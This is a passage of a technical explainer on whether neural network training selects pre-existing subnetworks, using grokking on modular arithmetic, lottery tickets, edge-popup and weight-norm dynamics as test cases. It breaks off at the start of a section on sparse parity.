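# Subnetwork selection as an explanation for grokking and for stability under norm constraints

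## Grokking, weight norms and subnetworks

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. Researchers disagree about whether this process builds a solution or mostly selects one that is already there. If it builds one, the network contains nothing useful at the start, and thousands of small steps put the solution together. The other possibility involves subnetworks, which are what remains of a network when some of its weights or neurons are set to zero. A large random network contains an enormous number of them. A few may happen to be good, or nearly good, and training may strengthen one of these while the rest fade. The selection hypothesis is the general claim that training works by this kind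 of selection.

Grokking and training under norm constraints are useful test cases for subnetwork selection. In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has fit its training data. Training is also often steadier when engineers fix or cap the overall size of the weights. Weight size matters in both cases, and it could also explain both without subnetworks.

### Grokking and its standard task

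Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. When they trained on half of the table, accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

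Most later work uses addition modulo a prime p. The input is a pair of numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. For p = 113, the pair (100, 50) has the answer 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) used this prime, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30 percent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, with about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs.

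In Nanda and colleagues' main run, training accuracy climbed to 100 percent, and the memorization phase was over by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test accuracy stayed low for thousands more epochs, then rose to nearly 100 percent at around epoch 10,000. The memorization time is the step at which training accuracy first passes some high threshold, and the generalization time is the step at which test accuracy does. The ratio of generalization time to memorization time measures the delay. It is roughly 7 in this run and on the order of 1,000 in the division experiment.

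The ratio is more informative than the difference, because a change of settings that makes all learning twice as slow doubles the difference but doesn't change the ratio. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) use the ratio for this reason in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, with a threshold of 95 percent for both curves. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, use 99 percent on the training data and 90 percent on the test data. The choice of thresholds can change the ratio considerably. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports a small run on addition modulo 17, with one random seed, in which memorization took about 400 steps. Test accuracy passed 50 percent at about step 7,000 and 90 percent at about step 10,500, so the ratio is about 18 or 26 depending on the test threshold. Ratios from different papers are therefore best treated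 as approximate.

The delay also depends heavily on the setup. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 configurations of a simple network on modular arithmetic and fitted a formula for the generalization time. Doubling the training data made generalization about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it only about 1.2 times faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed memorization and generalization separately on modular division, measuring memorization on randomly labeled data, where there is no rule to find. Both times fall as the model grows, but memorization time falls more steeply. Small models therefore generalize first and never show a delay, even when they have room to memorize the whole training set. Grokking begins at roughly the size where memorization becomes faster than generalization.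 Their fitted curves also implied that no model size would grok consistently for prime moduli above about 168, and at 197 and 199 they found no size that showed a delay in all ten of its runs.

Grokking thus occurs in a certain range of settings, and mostly on toy problems. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that it has little direct relevance to practice, because outside small algorithmic datasets researchers have generally had to inflate the initial weights to produce it. However, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, list work that found grokking-like behavior in GPT-style networks on reasoning tasks. Still, nearly all the detailed measurements come from arithmetic and from parity tasks, in which the network must determine whether a few relevant bits of a string contain an odd number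 of ones.

### The solution that the network reaches

Modular addition is popular partly because Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network ends up computing. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. For a frequency w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, the first layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The middle layers then combine these using the identity

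cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its partner for sin(w(a+b)). The last layer scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With p = 113, there is always a wrong answer that scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Adding up several frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer that nearly ties at one frequency usually scores badly at the others. The network in the main experiment used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any of the five from the output, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, a single frequency accounts for more than 85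 percent of the variation in activity. Each frequency has its own group of neurons, and these groups are natural candidates for the subnetworks in an explanation based on selection.

The network keeps changing during the long flat stretch in the test curve. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into memorization (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (to about 9,400) and cleanup (to about 14,000). During circuit formation, the network's answers on the training pairs depend increasingly on the five frequencies, though test accuracy barely moves. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, as the memorized solution disappears. This gradual progress rules out a random search that suddenly finds the answer. It does less to settle whether training builds the mechanism or selects one that already exists, since building a new mechanism and strengthening a weak existing one could both produce a smooth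 curve like this.

### Weight norm, weight decay and norm constraints

The sum of the squared weights also falls during circuit formation, and falls faster during cleanup. The square root of that sum is the weight norm, the usual measure of the weights' overall size. If a network has only three weights, 2, −3 and 6, their squares are 4, 9 and 36, which add up to 49, so the norm is 7. The third weight contributes 36/49 of the squared norm, or about 73 percent. This fraction is its norm share, and a subnetwork's norm share is the fraction its weights contribute together.

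Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step. In AdamW, the optimizer that most grokking experiments use, that fraction is the learning rate times the decay strength. Nanda and colleagues set these to 0.001 and 1, so each step removes a tenth of a percent. Our three weights become 1.998, −2.997 and 5.994, and the norm drops to 6.993. The norm shares don't change, so decay alone cannot favor one subnetwork over another. Any difference between them must come from the gradient, the part of each step that reduces the training loss, which builds some weights back up and not others. At these settings, a weight that receives no gradient loses half its size in about 700 steps, and after the 8,000 steps of circuit formation it is about one three-thousandth of its original size.

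It is less clear whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on this task without weight decay or another form of regularization (a technique that discourages overfitting). Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division experiment, which they ran to show how late generalization can come. Their run was about 25 times longer, and they trained on random batches, which adds noise. Either difference might explain the conflict.

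A norm constraint is a stricter rule that fixes or bounds the size of the weights throughout training. Suppose the norm is fixed at 7, and one training step moves the weights from (2, −3, 6) to (4, −4, 7). The new norm is 9, so the rule multiplies every weight by 7/9, which gives about (3.11, −3.11, 5.44). The training step increased the third weight from 6 to 7, but it ended up below 6 after rescaling because the other two grew proportionally more. Under a fixed norm, no weight can grow in magnitude unless another shrinks. A bound is looser, and a cap of 10 would have left (4, −4, 7) unchanged. Truong and colleagues use the fixed version as an experimental tool, a norm clamp that rescales the weights after every step to a norm they choose. This lets them change the norm deliberately instead of only observing it.

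### Masks, pruning and the lottery ticket procedure

A mask specifies a subnetwork by listing a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to remove. Applying the mask (1, 0, 1) to the weights (2, −3, 6) gives (2, 0, 6). The most common way to choose a mask is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Pruning one weight from this example removes the 2, so the mask is (0, 1, 1), and the remaining weights have 45/49 of the original squared norm, about 92 percent. Size is only a rough measure of importance, because a small weight in a critical place can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

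Engineers had known for years that they could prune most of the weights from a trained network without hurting it, but that the small network left over was hard to train from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) used magnitude pruning to investigate whether the difficulty came from the network's small size or its initial weights. Their procedure has four steps. Suppose the three weights began at random values of 0.5, −1 and 0.2.

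1. Train the full network. The weights go from (0.5, −1, 0.2) to (2, −3, 6).
2. Prune the smallest trained weights. The mask is (0, 1, 1).
3. Reset the surviving weights to their initial values, which gives (0, −1, 0.2).
4. Retrain this subnetwork alone, holding the pruned weight at zero, and compare it with the full network.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, trained in isolation, "can match the test accuracy of the original network" in no more training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket. Formally, it is defined by a mask that keeps far fewer weights than the full network has, and its accuracy must be at least as high.

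Frankle and Carbin repeated the cycle on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, removing 20 percent of the remaining weights each time. With 21 percent of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out data) 38 percent sooner than the full network. Its performance didn't fall back to the full network's until only 3.6 percent of the weights were left. In their most informative control, they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. At 21 percent, the subnetwork with its original starting weights learned 2.5 times faster than these reinitialized copies and was half a percentage point more accurate. So the particular starting weights mattered, as well as the pattern of connections.

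This result is weaker support for picking out than it looks, because the mask comes from the end of training. In the example, the third weight started as the smallest of the three and finished as the largest, so nobody could have chosen it by looking at the starting values. The procedure shows that a good subnetwork was available, but not that the full network got its accuracy by finding that one. Frankle and Carbin did suggest that ordinary training seeks out and trains such a subnetwork, but they labeled this further claim an untested conjecture.

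The original result also failed to carry over to larger models. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested standard image networks such as ResNet-50, trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. When reset to initialization, the heavily pruned subnetworks did no better than randomly pruned ones. They did do better when the weights were reset to a checkpoint saved early in training, about 5 percent of the way through for ResNet-50 and less than 1 percent for the smaller ResNet-20. The researchers stopped calling these subnetworks winning tickets because their starting weights were no longer random. This matters for the selection hypothesis because larger models need some training before the pruning procedure finds subnetworks that outperform randomly pruned ones.

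This procedure, known as rewinding, also requires a lot of training. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, needed 3,058 epochs to prune a ResNet-20 to 1.4 percent of its weights this way, against about 160 for well-known methods that prune before training starts. Those methods were much less accurate, reaching 63 to 70 percent instead of 81. They also fail a simple check that shuffles the mask within each layer, so they seem to find how many weights each layer needs but not which ones. Arora and Teuscher's own method, which searches for a whole mask at once near the start of training, came within a percentage point of rewinding's accuracy with about a tenth of the training.

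Interest in lottery tickets as a practical tool has faded, and Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Frankle saying in 2023 that people should no longer work on them as a research area. But lottery tickets are still useful as an experimental method. Minegishi and colleagues used them to study grokking by taking masks, which they call grokked tickets, from networks that had already grokked.

### What "stable" can mean

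Claims about norm constraints usually come down to a claim that training is more stable, and that word covers several different things.

The most familiar meaning of stability is that the loss neither diverges nor spikes. Another is that the weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers) stay within bounds. The two often hold or fail together. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe small networks in which the norm of the last layer plateaus and then grows rapidly, with a spike in the loss at the transition. But one can fail without the other. The same survey covers a failure in which the network's output scores grow so large that rounding error wipes out the gradient, and learning stops while the loss curve stays smooth.

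Engineers may also mean that settings transfer across model sizes, so that a learning rate tuned on a small model still works on a much larger one. This is separate from whether a single model trains well across a wide range of learning rates. A network might do so at every size while the best learning rate changes as the model grows.

Results also vary between random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other chance elements of a run. Song and Ye used ten seeds at each model size and counted a size as consistently grokking only if all ten runs showed a delay. With one seed per setting, as in the modulo 17 example, we can't tell how much of a result is due to chance.

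The last sense of stability is narrower and comes from Frankle and colleagues' work on rewinding. A network is stable in this sense if it reaches the same solution when the training data arrives in a different order. To test this, they copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies on different orderings, and measured the error of networks between them, with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α from 0 to 1. They counted the network as stable if the error along this line rose less than two percentage points above the average of the two ends. Only their smallest network was stable from initialization. ResNet-20 became stable after 3 percent of training and ResNet-50 after 20 percent. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable, and when they were reset to later checkpoints, they became stable and matched that accuracy at about the same point.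 Two copies of a ResNet-50 can start from the same weights, train without spikes or runaway weights, and end up about equally accurate, while a network halfway between them does no better than guessing.

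## The claim that training selects a subnetwork

The selection hypothesis could explain why the small networks left by pruning are hard to train from scratch. A large network contains far more subnetworks than a small one, so it is more likely to contain one whose random starting weights happen to be good, and training can concentrate on that one. Frankle and Carbin gave this reason when they proposed the lottery ticket conjecture, which says that training a large network works by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork.

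Their experiments also count against the possibility that the pruned weights are needed during training, even though the finished network can do without them. In small networks, a winning ticket trained without those weights from the first step still matches the full network. In larger networks, the pruned weights could still be necessary for training, because the subnetwork trains well only from a checkpoint reached by training the full network.

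Selection would also help to explain how training produces mechanisms with several parts. In modular addition, the network places numbers on a circle and later layers combine their positions, but neither part is useful without the other. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss right now, so it is hard to see how it would build either part first. If a random network already contains rough versions of both, improving either one reduces the loss straight away, so training can improve both together.

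John Wentworth's comment on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) extends the idea of selection from subnetworks to any set of candidate models that initialization fixes. The purest case is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that starts with every possible computer program and favors those that fit the data, without building or repairing any. Training a neural network can't be pure selection, because it changes the weights inside a subnetwork as well as the subnetwork's influence. People disagree about how much of the result of training is due to selection.

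### Three versions of the hypothesis

The strongest version of the claim, the pre-existing version, holds that the good subnetwork already performs the task passably at initialization and that training amplifies it. Kokotajlo (2020) described it this way in *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, which asks whether larger networks do better because they hold more tickets. Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) quotes his description, in which one subnetwork is "already decent at the task" and training reinforces it and dampens the others so that they don't interfere. The *lottery ticket hypothesis* page on the online forum LessWrong gives much the same account and credits it to Frankle and Carbin, whose own claim was weaker. Kokotajlo later added a note that a critic had convinced him his description went well beyond the evidence.

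Frankle and Carbin's conjecture is the trainable version, in which the well-initialized weights may perform poorly on the task until they are trained. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes training as identifying the subnetworks that happen to be easy to train, improving them and increasing their influence, and reducing the influence of the rest. It leaves open what makes a subnetwork easy to train.

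For image classifiers, the evidence favors the trainable version over the pre-existing one. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights of winning tickets move more than other weights during training, whereas the weights of a nearly finished solution should move less. They noted that this comparison may be biased, because magnitude pruning keeps weights that end up large, and many of those became large by moving. Their noise experiment avoids this problem. They added random noise to the tickets' starting weights, and noise half as large as the normal spread of those weights barely affected accuracy. Noise three times as large as the spread would probably ruin a nearly finished solution, but tickets with that much noise still did better than copies with completely new starting weights.

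Two other results covered in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* are consistent with this. Morcos and colleagues found that a ticket from one dataset still trains well on a different dataset or with a different optimizer. A stored solution to the first dataset would not obviously help with the second. Zhou and colleagues found that only the signs of a ticket's starting weights matter. They gave every positive weight the same value and every negative weight the opposite value, and the ticket trained about as well as before.

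The competition version, in which several subnetworks form during training and one displaces the others, makes a weaker claim about initialization. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this for modular addition, treating the frequencies a network can use as species competing for limited resources. Frequencies that start out strong or grow quickly are the most likely to survive. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes a "lottery ticket mechanism" on this task. Several frequencies usually survive together, so the winner is a group. For grokking, the more important competition is between a subnetwork that memorizes the training data and one that generalizes.

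These versions can overlap. Ding and colleagues, for instance, describe the competing solutions as already present at initialization. But researchers can test the versions separately because they predict different results from isolating the eventual winner before training starts.

### Good subnetworks in random networks

The pre-existing version requires random networks to contain good subnetworks, and they do. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple argument for expecting this. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork is good without any training, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none is good is roughly (1 − q)^S. A network with only 100 weights has 2^100 subnetworks, or about 10^30. If one in 10^20 were good, there would be around ten billion good ones. The argument is an intuition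 rather than a proof, because the formula treats subnetworks as independent when they actually share weights.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that, for any target network whose weights are not too large, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that gives almost the same output as the target on every input up to a fixed size. The required width grows only polynomially with the target's size and the precision required, and the subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

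The proof works by finding a replacement in the random network for each weight in the target. For example, one connection in the target might multiply its input x by 0.3. The random network has two layers of weights to replace this connection, and the neurons between them use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron with an incoming weight near 0.5 and an outgoing weight near 0.6 contributes about 0.3x when x is positive and nothing when x is negative. A second neuron, with weights near −0.5 and −0.6, contributes about 0.3x when x is negative and nothing when x is positive. With the other connections masked, the pair behaves like a single weight of about 0.3. In a wide enough layer, suitable pairs almost certainly exist for every weight in the target.

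Later proofs need much less width. According to *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025), Pensia and colleagues reduced the extra width to a logarithmic factor, which is close to the best possible. They did this by approximating each target weight with a sum of several random weights instead of a single one. Twenty random numbers have about a million subset sums, so one is likely to be very close to the target. Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to attention, the component that lets transformers combine information from different positions in the input. Their result covers transformers without normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passed through the network.

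The theorem holds for every target, which limits its support for the selection hypothesis. The same random network contains a subnetwork that adds modulo 113, one that memorizes the training pairs and gets the rest wrong, and one that gives a wrong answer every time. The existence of a good subnetwork therefore can't explain why training ends up with a good one.

A mask's power also depends on whether it removes individual weights or whole neurons. Malach and colleagues showed that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is no more powerful than leaving the first layer random and training only the second, which can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. In modular addition, the natural candidates for selection are groups of neurons that share a frequency, so the stronger theorem about individual weights doesn't directly apply to them.

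### How edge-popup finds an untrained subnetwork

Knowing that a good mask exists doesn't make it easy to find. Malach and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible dataset, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. This is a worst-case result, and real datasets can be easier. Ramanujan and colleagues found good masks on photographs with an algorithm called edge-popup. It never changes a weight. Instead, it gives each weight a separate score and trains the scores:

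1. Set the weights to random values, freeze them, and give each one a starting score.
2. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores are in the top k percent, and treat the rest as zero.
3. Run a batch of training examples through this subnetwork and measure the loss.
4. Adjust the score of every weight, including the masked ones, and return to step 2.

The fourth step needs a trick. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the true gradient is zero and gives no guidance. Edge-popup ignores the cutoff when it calculates the gradient, a shortcut known as a straight-through estimator. For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, the update is

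new score = old score − α × (∂L/∂I) × w × Z

where α is the learning rate, Z is the output of neuron u, I is the total input to neuron v, and ∂L/∂I is the change in the loss per unit increase in that input.

Suppose the loss would fall if neuron v received more input, with ∂L/∂I = −0.5, and let α and Z both be 1. A masked weight of 0.04 has a score of 0.50, and an active weight of −0.03 has a score of 0.51. After one update, the masked weight's score rises by 0.02 to 0.52, and the active weight's score falls by 0.015 to 0.495. If only one of them can be active, the positive weight replaces the negative one. The neuron's input then rises by 0.07, which reduces the loss by about 0.035. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such swaps reduce the loss on the current batch whenever the change is small enough for a linear estimate to hold.

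They tested the method on ImageNet with a Wide ResNet-50, a large image network. They gave the random weights in each layer the same magnitude and random signs, and kept 30 percent of them. The resulting subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and was 73.3 percent accurate, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. The full Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1 percent when trained normally. With weights drawn from a bell curve, the subnetwork reached only 68 percent. In smaller experiments, masks that kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights worked best, and accuracy fell to chance as the share kept approached 100 percent, which is the full random network.

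Edge-popup is sensitive to how many weights it keeps in each layer, and existence theorems don't show how to choose that number. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, call this the main obstacle now that existence is "no longer in doubt". Their method gives each layer a matching set of dummy scores with no weights attached, and keeps the top half of the combined list. Real weights have to outscore the dummies, so the number that survive in each layer adjusts during the search. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. With 90 percent of the weights removed, double-scoring reached 78.0 percent accuracy and edge-popup reached 77.7 percent. The main practical gain at this sparsity is therefore not having to tune how many weights each layer keeps.

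Edge-popup changes only the mask, so researchers can also run it on a network that has memorized its training data to see whether the network already contains a generalizing subnetwork.

### From existence to training

Edge-popup measures how well a subnetwork performs with the rest of the network switched off, whereas ordinary training measures the loss of the whole network. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) argues that the existence of good subnetworks at initialization does not imply that gradient descent will find them or focus on them.

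Wentworth makes a stronger objection. He doubts that any neuron in a random network reliably responds to dogs, and he thinks training would need something like that to amplify. A mask can produce a dog detector, but only by disconnecting its neurons from everything else that feeds into them. In the full network, those neurons don't correlate usefully with dogs, so gradient descent has no signal there to amplify. Wentworth argues that pruning creates much of the ability that people attribute to the subnetwork.

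He illustrates this with an imaginary network that has many connections between every pair of neurons, with strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask can produce any total strength between any two neurons, and therefore any circuit with that number of neurons. Yet nobody would say the original network contained anything useful. The example is extreme, but Malach and colleagues' proof uses random weights in a similar way, as a large supply of parts to select from.

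A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that requiring a single dog-detecting neuron is too strict. Every weight belongs to many good and bad subnetworks, and its gradient roughly reflects how much it contributes to each. Training could use these gradients to select subnetworks. But the signal from any particular subnetwork could be very weak, since half of all possible masks include any given weight.

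Some of the best evidence on this point comes from an experiment by Christopherson and colleagues, who applied masks from networks pruned during training to the original random weights and measured accuracy with no further training. Masks from iterative magnitude pruning, which repeats the cycle of training, pruning and resetting, reached 64 percent with a tenth of the weights left. Random masks scored about 9 percent, roughly chance. So the subnetwork that pruning found after training was already passable before training, as the pre-existing version claims. However, accuracy ranged from 18 to 76 percent depending on the pruning method.

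It also has another explanation. A mask taken from a trained network carries information about the training data, and setting weights to zero is itself a change to the network. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports that when Zhou and colleagues held the pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero, the good performance disappeared. They suggested that these weights were already heading toward zero, so removing them completed part of the training. A more direct test of the conjecture would compare a mask found by searching the untrained weights with one found by training and pruning, to see whether they agree more than chance would predict.

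Selection also explains little if almost any subnetwork would work. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, a random subset of the weights is enough for further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as long as the subset isn't too small. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because these models don't start from random weights. The paper also cites experiments on image tasks in which random subnetworks did worse than winning tickets. How much better a winning ticket is than a random subnetwork seems to depend on the task and on how much training has already happened.

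### Whether a subnetwork is the right unit

Wentworth proposed keeping the idea of selection but changing what training selects. When a network is very large, each weight moves only slightly during training, so a linear formula can approximate the result:

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, Δθ is the change that training makes, and ∂f/∂θ is how sensitive the output is to each weight. Every possible Δθ gives a different function of the input x. Wentworth calls this set of functions the parameter tangent space and treats each function in it as a ticket. Training then picks a ticket that fits the data, and masks are no longer involved.

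This version fits grokking poorly. As another commenter on his post pointed out, under this approximation individual neurons compute the same functions throughout training, so it can't explain how networks learn new features. In modular addition, most of the middle-layer neurons that Nanda and colleagues studied came to respond to a single frequency, and the linear approximation can't account for that change.

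A less drastic revision is to replace subnetworks with subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions in which the weights can move, and each direction can involve many weights. Perhaps the loss is smooth and roughly bowl-shaped along a few of these directions, and training makes progress there while the other directions add noise that mostly averages out. A mask could easily miss this. If only the sum of two weights matters, the important direction changes both equally, and a mask that removes either weight misses half of it.

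Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, provide evidence for a related idea, that training selects subspaces of a network's activations instead of a subset of its weights. They froze the random inner layers of a two-layer transformer and trained only the input layer, which converts numbers into internal signals, and the output layer, which converts those signals into answers. On addition modulo 199, a network 1,024 units wide reached 100 percent test accuracy, and its input layer represented the numbers in circles like those in fully trained networks. At a width of 16, the same method reached 1.3 percent, while full training reached 97.2 percent.

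A transformer 128 units wide with frozen inner layers learned about 5 percent of a table of random facts, while a fully trained one learned 80 percent. Random inner layers seem better suited to addition than to arbitrary facts. This is good evidence that machinery for modular addition exists at initialization, at least in wide networks. It is weaker evidence for the pre-existing version, because the solution used no sparse subnetwork and depended on roughly 400,000 trained numbers in the input and output layers. When Zhong and Andreas trained only one of those layers, test accuracy stayed near 1 percent or below.

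### Selection as a change in norm shares

Talk of strengthening one subnetwork and suppressing the rest needs a measure, and the norm share provides one. Divide the weights into groups, with each weight in exactly one group. Let wᵢ be the weights in group i, and uᵢ the rate at which training is changing them. Define

sᵢ = 2(wᵢ · uᵢ) / |wᵢ|²

The dot product wᵢ · uᵢ multiplies each weight by its own rate of change and adds up the results. It is positive when training is, on balance, pushing the group away from zero. The group's squared norm |wᵢ|² changes at the rate sᵢ|wᵢ|², so sᵢ is its proportional growth rate. The total squared norm grows at the average of these rates, weighted by the groups' shares. Dividing the group by the total gives the change in its share pᵢ:

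dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(sᵢ − average s)

A group gains share exactly when it grows faster than average. In the earlier example, one training step moved three weights from (2, −3, 6) to (4, −4, 7). The third weight had a growth rate of 0.33, and the other two together had a rate of 1.08. The weighted average was 0.53, so the third weight should lose share even though it grew. The equation predicts that its share falls from 73 percent to 59 percent, but it actually falls to 60 percent. The two figures differ because the equation is exact only in continuous time and this step was large.

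Uniform weight decay lowers every group's growth rate and the average by the same amount, so it cancels out of the equation. Rescaling all the weights to hold the norm fixed cancels for the same reason. Both can still affect selection through the gradient. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient is small and the shares barely change. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the loss rises again, and the larger gradient can favor one group over another.

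The equation has the same form as the replicator equation in evolutionary theory, where a type spreads if its fitness exceeds the population's average. This form doesn't guarantee that one type will take over. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) studies a replicator system called a hypercycle, in which the types form a loop and each type's fitness depends on how common the previous one is. With nine types, the system has an equilibrium at which each makes up a ninth of the population. Groups of weights that depend on each other could share the norm in a similar way.

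The winner-takes-all curve appears when one group of weights has a constant advantage. Suppose a subnetwork starts with 1 percent of the squared norm and its growth rate exceeds that of the other weights by 0.02 per step. The ratio of its share to the rest then grows exponentially from 1/99. The subnetwork holds half the squared norm after ln(99)/0.02 steps, or about 230, and 99 percent after about 460.

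| Step | Norm share of the subnetwork |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 200 | 36% |
| 230 | 50% |
| 300 | 80% |
| 460 | 99% |

The subnetwork gains 6 percentage points in the first 100 steps and about 46 in the 100 steps around the midpoint. A constant advantage can therefore produce a long wait followed by a fast switch, which looks something like grokking. These numbers are only an illustration based on an assumed growth rate. The subnetwork's share of the squared norm takes about 220 steps to go from 10 to 90 percent, however small it is at the start. The share would have to start at about 10^−20 for the wait before 10 percent to last ten times as long as this switch. A very long plateau with a very sharp jump therefore needs something more, such as growth rates that change during training or accuracy that depends on a threshold.

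The equation is not evidence for selection, because it is an accounting identity that holds for any division of the weights and any training method, including one that builds its solution from scratch. It is also easy to identify a successful subnetwork after training. Magnitude pruning, for example, keeps the largest final weights, so the subnetwork it finds will have a large share of the final norm almost by definition. The hypothesis has empirical content only if researchers can predict growth rates early in training from the subnetwork alone, without looking at how the full network turns out. If a group's growth depends mostly on the other weights, the group isn't really an independent candidate for selection.

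A subnetwork's norm share can also differ from its share of the output. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. If both weights started at 1, their combined squared norm rises from 2 to about 100. Large weights can cancel each other out, or feed a neuron that never becomes active. Showing that one subnetwork has taken over therefore requires a second measurement, such as how much accuracy falls when the subnetwork is removed.

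### What each version predicts

The version of the claim in which the subnetwork exists before training makes the strongest prediction about grokking. If the starting weights are masked to keep only the subnetwork that eventually generalizes, the masked network should already do better than chance on the test data, while random masks of the same size should not. The subnetwork's early share of the norm and its growth rate should also predict how long the full network takes to generalize.

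The trainable version of the claim allows that subnetwork to start at chance. It predicts that the subnetwork, trained alone from its original weights, will generalize with much less delay than the full network. Other subnetworks with the same number of weights and the same norm should not show this advantage, because otherwise size or norm would be enough to explain it.

In the competition version, the memorizing and generalizing subnetworks should both be measurable during the plateau, before test accuracy rises. Test accuracy should jump when the generalizing subnetwork begins to affect the output more than the memorizing one does, and suppressing the memorizing one should make the jump happen earlier. Early removal of a subnetwork that would otherwise have lost might also change which one wins, which would be surprising if the best subnetwork were determined at initialization.

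The predictions for norm constraints are less direct, because rescaling cancels out of the equation. A constraint can still change the speed of selection. If a norm clamp halves the weights and the updates stay the same size, every growth rate doubles, and so does the relative step size (the size of an update divided by the size of the weights it changes). A change in timing under a clamp therefore doesn't distinguish selection from an ordinary step-size effect.

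Selection can explain stability only if the instability comes from weights outside the winning subnetwork. Under a fixed norm, those weights must shrink as the winning subnetwork grows, whereas without a constraint they can stay large even as their share falls. In the pre-existing version, a mask chosen at initialization should identify the weights that cause instability. In the trainable version, the winning subnetwork should train stably by itself from its original weights. The competition version predicts that a constraint helps mainly once rival subnetworks have formed, and that a cap has no effect until the norm reaches it. All three versions imply that a norm constraint should help a winning subnetwork much less when it trains alone, because there are no other weights to suppress.

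## Subnetworks found in networks that grok

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) introduced the idea that grokking is a contest between subnetworks. They trained small networks on a parity task and found that six or eight neurons out of 1,000 took over the predictions when the network generalized. Minegishi and colleagues later cut subnetworks out of networks that had grokked, reset them to their starting weights, and found that these subnetworks learned with hardly any delay. Both results fit the selection hypothesis, but neither shows directly that training selected the subnetwork, because both groups identified it from a finished network.

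### A few neurons take over on sparse parity

Each input in Merrill and colleagues' task is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The three positions never change, but the network has to learn them from examples. If the values there are 1, −1 and −1, the answer is 1, and flipping any one of them changes it to −1. Only one or two of the three values give no information about the answer, so finding part of the rule doesn't improve the network's predictions.

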